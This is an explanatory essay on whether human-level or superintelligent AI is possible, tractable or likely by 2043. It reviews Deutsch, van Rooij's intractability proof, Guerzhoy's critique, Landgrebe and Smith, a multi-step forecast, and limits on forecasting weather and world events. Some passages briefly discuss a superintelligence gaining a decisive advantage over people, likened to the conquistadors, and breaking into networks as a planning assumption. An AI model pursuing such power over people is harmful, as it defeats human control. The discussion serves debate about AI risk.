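AI Impacts gives the example of making a waterfall do exactly what Niagara Falls has done for the last ten minutes, which is physically possible but may be intractable for ever. It must be possible, because it has just happened. But about 1.7 million cubic metres of water can go over the falls in that time, which is nearly 6 × 10^34 molecules. Nobody recorded where the molecules went, and even if someone had a fairly detailed description, small errors would grow until the new waterfall looked quite different.

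Deutsch could reply that this is not yet a task. He requires a task to describe its inputs and outputs by their own properties, and "what Niagara just did" only refers to an event. We would have to specify the water's movements and how accurate the copy must be. Quantum theory forbids a machine that perfectly copies an unknown state, so a law does rule out the strictest version of the example.

A looser version might require every litre of water to be within a centimetre of the right place. No law obviously forbids someone with the specification from controlling water that precisely. But the specification may no longer be obtainable, since much of the evidence was in light and sound that has scattered. So a task can be achievable with the right knowledge even if nobody can ever get that knowledge. Deutsch would probably say that the laws forbid recovering the specification, but an ordinary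 engineer would say that the task is possible but we cannot do it.

### Finding the input of a hash function

AI Impacts mentions a second example only in a note, but it is easier to analyse. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of bits. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and changing one letter of the input typically changes about half of them. Calculating the output takes a tiny fraction of a second, but to find an input that produces a given output, someone who knows no shortcut has to try one input after another.

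This takes about 2^256 trials, or 1.2 × 10^77. Lloyd's limit allows a kilogram of matter about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Even if each trial took only one operation, the search would last

2^256 / (5 × 10^50) ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^18 years

That is about 500 million times the present age of the universe, but the limit is for a one-kilogram computer. A computer with a ten-thousandth of the Moon's mass, running at the same limit per kilogram, could finish in about a year. Whether physics rules out the search therefore depends on the resources allowed. For a 512-bit hash, a computer made of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe would need roughly 5 × 10^42 years.

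Knowledge can greatly change these figures. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover discovered that a quantum computer can search N possibilities in about √N steps. For a 256-bit hash that is 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, and Lloyd's limit would allow a kilogram of matter to perform that many operations in far less than a second. But Grover's steps must run one after another, so a practical machine doing a billion steps a second would take about 10^22 years. Someone may also find a weakness in the hash function itself. Nobody has proved that no such shortcut exists, and P = NP would imply that one does, though perhaps not a practical one.

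The example also shows that "given the right knowledge" can mean being given the answer. For any particular hash, the right knowledge could simply be the input. Someone who knew the input could type it in at once, but the problem was to find it.

We usually want a machine that can find an input for any hash, within a given time and with given resources. If there is no shortcut, mathematics and the physical limits on computing speed together make this impossible. Deutsch can accept that, because he thinks the laws of physics determine which computations are tractable. The hash therefore does not refute his division, but we may have no idea which side of it a difficult task is on.

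### Why building intelligence may be easier

AI Impacts says that tasks specified by a reference, such as "Niagara ten minutes ago", tend to be intractable for two reasons. It may be hard to turn the reference into a description that someone can act on, or the description may be too hard to carry out. AI Impacts thinks neither problem seems to apply to superhuman intelligence.

It says little in support of this, but there are good reasons to agree. Reproducing Niagara requires one particular arrangement of matter, whereas a capability can be realised in many ways. Emulating Einstein himself might be as hopeless as reproducing the waterfall, since he died in 1955 and much of the detail in his brain is lost. But a machine would not need his memories or exact pattern of neurons to be as good at physics as he was.

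A hash function's output also doesn't show when a guess is close, because a near miss produces output that looks like any other wrong output. AI developers, by contrast, can measure small improvements and build on them, and evolution produced human brains by accumulating such improvements.

AI Impacts adds that people already create human-level intelligence by having children, but accepts that this does not show they could design a different kind of intelligent system. It also argued in 2022 that AI could already do many human-like tasks to some degree, so it would be somewhat surprising if doing them as well as people do required completely different methods. That argument is stronger now that later language models, using broadly similar methods, have improved so much.

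### Will every important technology eventually arrive?

Bostrom (2009) proposed a related idea in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints, so the conjecture already takes shortages into account.

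Deutsch's claim is about what people could do. He told Patel that unlimited horizons do not guarantee that we will get anywhere, and that we might start to decline tomorrow. Bostrom's conjecture is about what people will do, but it covers only important basic capabilities. Nobody needs an exact repeat of Niagara Falls, so our failure to produce one would not count against the conjecture.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be possible but so difficult that people would never develop it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues. If Deutsch's argument works, no possible technology is too difficult to develop with the right knowledge. But people might still never create that knowledge, and his argument gives no reason to expect them to develop everything they could.

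Bostrom suggests that general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. This is plausible for a tool that many industries could use, but less convincing for Pinker's example of a nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, though the relevant capability there is cleaning floors, which other machines already provide. Bostrom also notes that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it.

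According to AI Impacts, a more specific reason to expect superhuman AI is that it would be extremely valuable. If it did most human work better or more cheaply, its value would be at least comparable to that of the global labour market, and its creators could probably keep a substantial share. AI Impacts considers this step relatively uncertain, because social or legal consequences could cancel out the incentive to build it.

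### Are people already universal explainers?

Deutsch's views on knowledge also lead him to deny that a machine could be fundamentally more intelligent than people. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can provide them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something else, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which he likens to appealing to the supernatural.

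Deutsch concludes that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can understand. He guesses that a true AI would be one too, and therefore a person. He told Patel that brains can run any program, subject to limits on speed and memory, and that any technology that makes a machine think faster could also speed up our own thinking. If love or mathematical insight needs some special part of the brain, an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain could replace that part.

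Deutsch's view allows for superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, because a system could greatly outperform us through speed and memory alone, as Aaronson's accelerated Einstein would. The view rules out only a mind whose ideas we could never understand, however much time and equipment we had.

The blog post *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that he confuses universality in theory with performance in practice. A pocket-sized computer and a supercomputer can run the same programs if both have unlimited time and memory, but nobody would call them equally capable. The post adds that a radically augmented person would be a different kind of intelligence, so the possibility of augmentation does not show what unaugmented people can understand.

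Deutsch accepts much of the point about performance. He told Patel that we could not solve some route-planning problems within the age of the universe. He cares about what is possible in principle, but the practical difference in performance matters a great deal to anyone who has to compete with a machine. Engineers can already give a program more processors but cannot yet do the same for a brain.

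Another objection is that running a program does not require understanding it. Someone with enough paper could work through a superintelligence's program by hand and have no idea what it was thinking, like Searle in his Chinese room. One reply to the forum post similarly argues that a child in kindergarten could learn to manipulate the symbols of an advanced theory without knowing why anyone would want to. Another reply points out that Deutsch does not simply equate computing with explaining. But then the universality of computers cannot establish that people can explain everything, and he has to rely on his comparison with the supernatural.

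That comparison seems unfair to Rees. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but that does not make it supernatural, and other minds could likewise understand things that we cannot. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike chimpanzees, have made a jump to universality. He may be right, but we would find it hard to tell, since we cannot list the ideas that we are unable to have.

More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether these adults could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, except for people with serious brain defects, because the differences between people lie in knowledge, interests and culture. Patel then cited studies in which identical twins raised in different families had very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified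 trait might affect how adults treat both twins. This is possible, but it is a weak reply from someone who insists later in the same interview that a claim of impossibility needs an explanation.

Deutsch has also agreed that a future GPT-8 would convince him that it had general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and explained why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports this test, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a conversation on 24 September 2025 in which Altman suggested that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years. For Deutsch, the choice of problem matters as well as the solution, because he thinks that human thought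 consists mainly of choosing what to aim at. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not enough, since mathematicians had chosen that problem long before Claude existed.

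## Has anyone shown that human-level machines are possible in principle but unreachable in practice?

No one has shown this, although several authors have tried. A machine that no law of nature forbids could still be impossible to build in practice. As the philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked, "possible in principle bakes no bread". Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) quote him in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, then present what they regard as a proof that engineers cannot feasibly create human-like minds by training machines on data.

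### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and her colleagues accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they agree that some program would behave as people do. They ask how hard it would be to find one. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions, with error-free data and any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

Each example in the data pairs a situation s with something that a person might do in it. Situations are strings of n bits, so n measures how complex they are. Let B be the set of all behaviours under consideration, and B_s the smaller set that people might display in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, for which

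Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose people might do any of 5 things out of 100 in every situation. Random choice would be right 5 per cent of the time, and a program that was right 6 per cent of the time would pass. Ingenia needs only a small probability of finding such a program.

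Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no practical method can meet even this very low standard. Their proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random examples, each consisting of an n-bit input and a label that is 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof then runs:

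1. Suppose a method M solves Ingenia's task in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly have found one that noticeably beats a coin toss. If no short program can do that, M cannot have found one.
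5. The best program's score therefore reveals which case holds, so M makes an NP-hard problem easy. If that cannot happen, there is no such method as M.

"Intractable" here means that the time or data required grows faster than any fixed power of n. Ingenia might succeed in very simple situations, but the time or data needed would become astronomical as situations grew more complex. The result depends on the unproven but widely accepted assumption that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly, even by programs that make random choices.

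Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and call existing systems "decoys". They add that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would also be a fast way to make the whole mind.

### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap in the proof. The examples from Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people, so a method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on them. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The proof excludes only a method that can learn from every source of examples that a computer can generate efficiently,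 but Ingenia needs a method that works on just one source, human behaviour.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves, which rules out most possible sequences of moves. Van Rooij has stressed that the proof does not allow completely arbitrary data, since a computer must be able to generate the data efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows plenty of data that no human would produce.

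He also shows that the same proof would rule out learning tasks that are known to be feasible. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs" and conclude that learning to classify photographs is intractable. Neural networks learned to do this well in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. By the same reasoning, it would be intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which a program can check by averaging the pixel values.

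The mistake is like calling a particular puzzle hard because it belongs to a family that includes hard puzzles. For example, 3-SAT is thought to be hard in general, but the version with only two variables in each condition is easy. Van Rooij and her colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as their idealised version. Giving Ingenia perfect data did make the idealised version easier, but allowing data of almost any kind made it harder, so their conclusion doesn't follow.

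To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is hard. One idea is that people can follow any algorithm, so they could calculate a hash function by hand, and nobody knows how to learn a good hash function from its inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy answers that people need pen and paper for long calculations, and that a record of the written steps might make the method learnable. If the training data also included code for the algorithm, a system could use that. Leaving out the important part can always make data unlearnable, as when someone encrypts messages with a secret one-time pad, but people cannot predict those messages either.

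A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make a learning method better suited to some data than to others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, suit photographs because they look for the same local patterns everywhere in an image. No proof rules out a bias that suits human behaviour. Children learn to act like people from far less text than a language model reads, presumably because evolution gave them suitable biases. This shows that a suitable starting point exists, though not that engineers can easily find one.

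Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that the task is tractable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) considers a wider range of arguments and similarly concludes that even those that can be stated formally are far from proofs, often because they rely on worst-case results, which leave the average case open.

### Better than chance

Language models make the theorem harder to apply to human data, because its standard is so low. Suppose the situation is a typed question and the behaviour is a reply of 100 characters. Nearly all strings of that length are gibberish, so a random reply is practically never appropriate. A model that replied appropriately once in a hundred attempts would do far better than chance, and current models reply appropriately most of the time.

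Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They say that AI looks human-like only in lenient tests, and that however much it improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". But n bits can describe 2^n situations. If n is 1,000, that is about 10^301 situations, and a program that erred in only one in a million would still be wrong in about 10^295 of them. People presumably make exponentially many mistakes in this sense too.

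A defender could say, perhaps rightly, that the difficulty begins only in situations more complex than anyone has tested. But the theorem describes how the required resources grow as n increases without limit. It does not give the size at which they become impractical, so we cannot tell from it whether machines will run into trouble before they reach the complexity of ordinary human life. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that AI has already brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains unbroken. We would expect this if many useful problems are much easier than the worst cases.

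Even a sound version of the theorem would apply only to machines that behave like people. The best chess programs choose moves that no human would, and some learned by playing against themselves, without studying human games. Since a capability is defined by its results, a machine could outperform us at everything in Bostrom's definition and still fail Ingenia's test because it behaves too differently from us.

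### Does building a mind require a model of it?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), AI company founder Jobst Landgrebe and philosopher Barry Smith argue for a stronger conclusion, that mathematics makes it impossible for any AI to equal human intelligence. A reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* chose the book after looking for the best book-length technical argument against an imminent AI catastrophe.

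The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, examines the argument in detail. As Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, presents it, its main steps are:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough for engineers to rely on it.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
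4. Therefore, nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its behaviour depends on much more of its history than the last step or two, and if averaging over space and time loses information about it. They count fluid turbulence as one of the simplest examples. They think even an approximate model of such a system would fail, because its errors would grow exponentially.

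Rapaport replies that "no mathematical model can" may mean either that no known method works or that no method could ever work. Much of the book gives detailed evidence that known methods fail, but its conclusion requires the second claim. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, but they offer no such proof. They appeal to physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever be developed. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says it would take a revolution more significant than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe do not expect one.

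Rapaport points out that people who lived before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either. Concluding that something is impossible because no known mathematics can do it is like concluding that it is possible because no known law forbids it.

The argument depends even more on the premise that engineers must emulate the brain, which seems false. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its internal steps, from simulating it more loosely, which requires only the same results. Most AI researchers want the results. They also don't need to match any particular brain exactly, because human abilities cover a wide range and a machine only has to fall within that range.

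People often build things that they cannot model completely. Engineers build aircraft that fly safely through turbulent air, although they cannot calculate the air's motion exactly. Evolution produced brains without modelling anything. Developers choose a language model's structure and training procedure, but they cannot predict what the trained network will write, and they understand only part of what happens inside it.

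Landgrebe and Smith have a better reply than insisting on emulation. They hold that no predictive model can fit the data that a complex system produces, and a trained network is a mathematical model made of billions of simple equations. But this reply depends on how closely a model has to fit. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard that human drivers don't meet. Rapaport argues that all thinking relies on partial models, and that a mind that tried to take account of everything would be unable to act.

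Exponentially growing errors do prevent some kinds of prediction. Meteorologists cannot predict whether it will rain in Buffalo on a given afternoon next year, but their models still produce realistic storms. Likewise, a machine could match Einstein at physics without reproducing his thoughts.

Conversation provides a clearer test, because Landgrebe and Smith regard mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. They wrote that one could not "even begin to collect" enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. In 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably gave such replies already, whether or not it understood them. Landgrebe and Smith also expected machines to keep failing to understand puns, which current models routinely explain. Their second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) nevertheless kept the same core argument. They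 could point out that today's models still make strange mistakes and that robots cope badly with unfamiliar rooms. Those are real weaknesses, but current failures alone do not prove that human-level AI is mathematically impossible.

### Ten steps to 2043

Other sceptics don't claim that human-level machines are impossible. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) agree that artificial general intelligence is possible and expect it to arrive eventually. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They entered the essay in a contest that asked about AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They call this "transformative AGI" and took it to mean AI that does most human work for under 25 dollars an hour by 2043.

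They listed ten things that would have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The last column shows where each stood at the end of 2026.

| Step | Estimate in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Rapid progress, but abilities remain uneven |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | Achieved for much mathematics and programming, not for most physical work |
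| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Achieved for tasks such as translation, not for nearly all work |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Not achieved |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | Supply growing fast, eventual need unknown |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Still on track, open until 2043 |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Still on track, open until 2043 |
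| No derailment by war | 70% | Still on track, open until 2043 |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Still on track, open until 2043 |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | Still on track, open until 2043 |

The overall estimate is the product of all ten:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 per cent. Multiplying many probabilities gives a low figure even when each is high. Ten steps with a 90 per cent chance each have only a 35 per cent chance of all succeeding, and at 80 per cent each the figure is 11 per cent. The two forecasters admit that a method like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds".

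The method can still be sound, because a project that needs ten things is less likely to succeed than one that needs any single one of them. But the estimates have to account for how the steps affect each other. Suppose two steps each have a 50 per cent chance, and both happen if and only if the same breakthrough occurs. The chance of both happening is then 50 per cent, not 25. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for such links. For example, they raised both the chance of rapid chip production and the risk of war in a world already close to transformative AGI. They were pessimistic about AI's ability to speed up hardware progress, because they thought chips were approaching limits set by semiconductor physics.

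None of the forecast's ten steps is complete as defined, though machines have met parts of several. If the steps for algorithms and learning were certain, the forecast would rise from 0.4 to about 1.7 per cent. If the cost step were certain too, it would be about 10 per cent, and with robots, chips and electricity added, about 38 per cent. The years that have passed without a derailment make much less difference. If the risk of a derailing war were spread evenly up to 2043, getting through the first three and a half years would raise the estimated chance of avoiding one only from 70 to about 75 per cent.

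The cost of running the AI matters most, and its estimate is very uncertain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, which would require between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A rough count of the signals at the brain's synapses gives only about 10^15 a second, which a single H100 can match, and an H100 rents for a few dollars an hour. Neither figure shows how much computation a well-designed AI would need. They allowed for this by giving a 20 per cent chance that the requirement would differ from the brain's by more than a factor of 10,000.

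Progress since 2023 suggests that the estimates of 60 per cent for the algorithms and 40 per cent for fast learning were too low. The forecast could still hold because of robots and costs. It would hold even if superintelligent machines existed but cost 1,000 dollars an hour, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that expensive superhuman AI would not count. They gave considerably higher odds for the years after 2043.

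### Impossible, intractable, unlikely or not worth building

People who say that human-level AI "can't be done" may be making any of four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It is impossible | A law or theorem that excludes every design | A single working example |
| It is intractable by this method | A proof that the method's cost grows too fast on the cases that matter | A shortcut for those cases |
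| It is unlikely by this date | Good estimates of the remaining steps and how they are linked | Faster progress than the estimates assumed |
| It is not worth building | Costs that exceed any benefit | Lower costs or new uses |

If human-level machines are impossible, no method will produce them by any date, but showing that a particular method fails, or that success is unlikely by a particular date, does not show that they are impossible. Landgrebe and Smith give evidence that certain methods fail and conclude that all methods must fail. Van Rooij and her colleagues argue that a method is intractable and conclude that success within decades is extremely unlikely. That conclusion also requires that human behaviour is among the hard cases and that engineers have no other way to produce the same abilities.

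Defenders of superintelligence can make the opposite mistake of assuming that what is possible is also practical. Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is possible, which is a good answer to someone who calls it impossible. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders never doubted that it is possible, and the existence of brains doesn't show that a project will pay for itself.

Dennett's bridge across the Atlantic and Pinker's nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner are examples of things that are not worth building. Companies are not investing in either, but they are spending enormous sums on general-purpose AI. Although investors can be wrong about what will be profitable, it is hard to argue that nobody will try to build human-level machines. It is more plausible that nobody will build machines for some particular jobs, such as repairing every model of antique clock, because a few skilled people may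 always do the work more cheaply.

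## What may be assumed about the powers of a superintelligence?

Suppose that someone does build a superintelligence. Many people assume that it could then cure every disease, talk anyone into anything or build machines atom by atom, as long as physics allows these things. That assumption combines two claims:

- Possible mind: the laws of nature allow a superintelligence.
- Possible feats: a superintelligence could do any given thing that the laws of nature allow.

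Even if physics allows a mind that greatly exceeds ours, it does not follow that such a mind could perform every feat physics allows. It could greatly exceed us without reaching the limits of physics, just as a cheetah sprints much faster than we do but comes nowhere near the speed of light. Most feats also take more than intelligence. If physics allows a feat, some physical system could perform it, given suitable materials, energy, information and time, but a particular superintelligence might lack any of these. Deutsch's view that the right knowledge would make every permitted feat achievable does not change this, because a superintelligence would still have to get that knowledge.

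### How close to the limits?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect machines to go very far. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that machines could get near the physical limits in every respect in which human brains fall short of them. They illustrate this with the gap in speed between transistors and neurons. Suppose a machine needed a thousand switchings, one after another, to do the work of a single neural signal. At a billion switchings a second, it would still be faster than a brain, whose fastest neurons they put at about a hundred signals a second, by a factor of

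10^9 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

They explain that this is a point about how quickly steps can follow one another, not an estimate of the hardware needed to simulate a neuron. This is a reasonable argument that physics allows very fast minds. On what such minds could do, they add that strong superiority in just one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage, and mention the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated far larger populations. The example is less clear than they suggest, because the conquistadors also had many local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population they were fighting.

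The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to use AI as another such tool.

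They also argue that in many tasks even a perfect performer would make mistakes, because the outcome depends partly on chance. They call this "irreducible error", and think people are already close to the limit this sets in forecasting political events and in persuading others to act against their own interests. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at either. They consider chess different because it rewards fast calculation, which few real tasks require.

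Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that there are limits to prediction but points out that humans may be far from them. We have to find out separately for each task how much room for improvement is left.

### Planning for the worst and predicting it

Someone who doubts that a superintelligence could do whatever physics allows can still sensibly plan as if it could. Cryptographers similarly assume that an attacker knows everything about their system except the secret key. Few attackers know that much, but a code that is safe against one who does is also safe against those who know less.

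Whether to plan in this way depends on the costs. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. On average, the precaution is worth its cost if

p × L > C

If a feat would cause a billion dollars in losses and the precaution against it costs a million, the precaution is worth taking as long as p, the probability of the feat, is higher than one in a thousand. So there can be good reason to guard against a feat that will probably never happen.

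A forecast, by contrast, requires an estimate of how likely the feat is. Knowing that physics allows the feat tells us almost nothing about its probability, except that we can't set it to zero on physical grounds. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes this objection to people who predict an explosive growth of machine intelligence. He says they must show more than that such growth is physically possible, because most research gets harder as it goes on. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but to less than one in the 2000s.

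People who forecast great powers for AI can still be specific. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. That forecast may be wrong, but it gives a rate, so events could disprove it. The claim that a superintelligence could do whatever physics allows gives no rate or date to check.

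Caution means assuming more capability when guarding against a superintelligence and less when relying on one. A security team may assume that a superintelligence could break into any network it can reach, but a health ministry should not cancel its cancer research on the assumption that one could quickly find a cure. These positions are consistent because they are precautions rather than forecasts.

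The cautious assumption can also be useless if taken literally. Most defences fail against an opponent who can do anything physics allows, leaving only the few that mathematics or physics guarantees, such as the one-time pad. Planners usually need to know which feats would require rare materials, large factories or long experiments, because people could notice or block those steps.

### How much can thinking replace experiments?

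Pinker argued in 2022 that experiments limit the pace of science. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster. In general, if a fraction f of a project's time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, then

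overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − f). Thorstad applies the same rule to computer programs. If nine tenths of a program's work can be sped up without limit and the rest cannot be sped up, the program can become at most ten times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good thinkers also reduce the time they spend waiting. They can find a faster test, run many tests at once, build a device that works whichever theory is true, or notice that old data already contain the answer. For example, Einstein's general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested its prediction about starlight during the 1919 eclipse, so Yudkowsky and Soares think careful people did not need to wait for the eclipse.

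This is a good reply when the data exist. Astronomers had been recording Mercury's position for centuries. But no amount of thinking can extract information that the data do not contain. Bayes' theorem shows why. For two theories A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B) × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

If both theories make the existing data equally probable, the last factor is 1, and the data give no reason to prefer either. A better thinker may judge more accurately how plausible each theory was to begin with, or design a better experiment to distinguish between them, but someone still has to run the experiment.

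### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasts start from measurements that are never exact, and Sotala notes that the errors grow as forecasters look further ahead. Suppose they double every two days. An initial error E₀ then grows after t days to

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(t/2)

If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some level M, it lasts for

T = 2 × log₂(M / E₀) days

Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by 2 × log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days, and a second thousandfold improvement adds another 20. In this simple model, accurate enough measurements could extend a forecast to any length, but an extra year would require measurements about 10^55 times more accurate.

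The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones. A gust that no instrument records can change a cloud within minutes, the cloud can change a storm within hours, and the storm can change the weather across a region within days. Each improvement in the detail of measurements therefore extends forecasts by less than the one before.

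An example shows how this can create a fixed horizon. Suppose that errors in features 500 km across take five days to spoil the forecast for features 1,000 km across. According to the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size multiplies this time by about 0.63. Errors in 250 km features therefore take 3.15 days to spoil the 500 km features, errors in 125 km features take 1.98 days to spoil those, and so on. If our instruments measured ever smaller features perfectly, the forecast for the 1,000 km features would last

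5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

and no longer. In real air, friction smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the series does not go on for ever. But by then the remaining terms add up to only about a second. Measuring the lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere at that level of detail would take some 5 × 10^27 sensors, which would themselves disturb the air.

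Lorenz's model gave forecast horizons of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. This result depends on how much of the air's energy is in small movements. If there were much less energy there, small errors would grow more slowly, and there might be no fixed horizon. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

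Forecasters have not reached that limit, so intelligence can still help. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast, a program trained on four decades of past weather, beat the leading conventional system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures of accuracy for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. So better forecasts for next week are technologically possible. But if Lorenz was right, no system with any realistic set of instruments could predict whether it will rain on a particular street one afternoon three months from now. A superintelligence could still cope with weather it could not predict, as a farmer does by building a greenhouse.

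### Forecasting world events

No existing theory of politics lets us calculate a similar horizon, so the evidence has to come from how well people and machines forecast. In a large US forecasting tournament that began in 2011, the most accurate participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead better than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Sotala thinks they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others. If so, a large gain in foresight does not always require an enormous increase in computation. An AI could also consider many more factors than any person.

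Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the trained people they had in mind were superforecasters, who may already be near the limit. Daniel Reeves makes a similar argument, which Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* Reeves coauthored a 2010 study of forecasts about American football games and film revenues, which found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent. Alexander replies that sports leagues match teams evenly to keep the results uncertain, whereas someone with a deep understanding of the subject could predict many political and economic events.

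Alexander then estimates how good a forecaster could be, using a scale on which an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. The best AI forecasters score about 30, human professionals about 35, and the best human team between 40 and 50. He makes three guesses at the limit by assuming that the last step up will be as large as some earlier one:

| Size of the last step | Limit on the scale | Probability given to an event that happens, when the market says 50% |
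|---|---|---|
| Simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| Professionals to the best human team | 65 | 56% |
| Human champions to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

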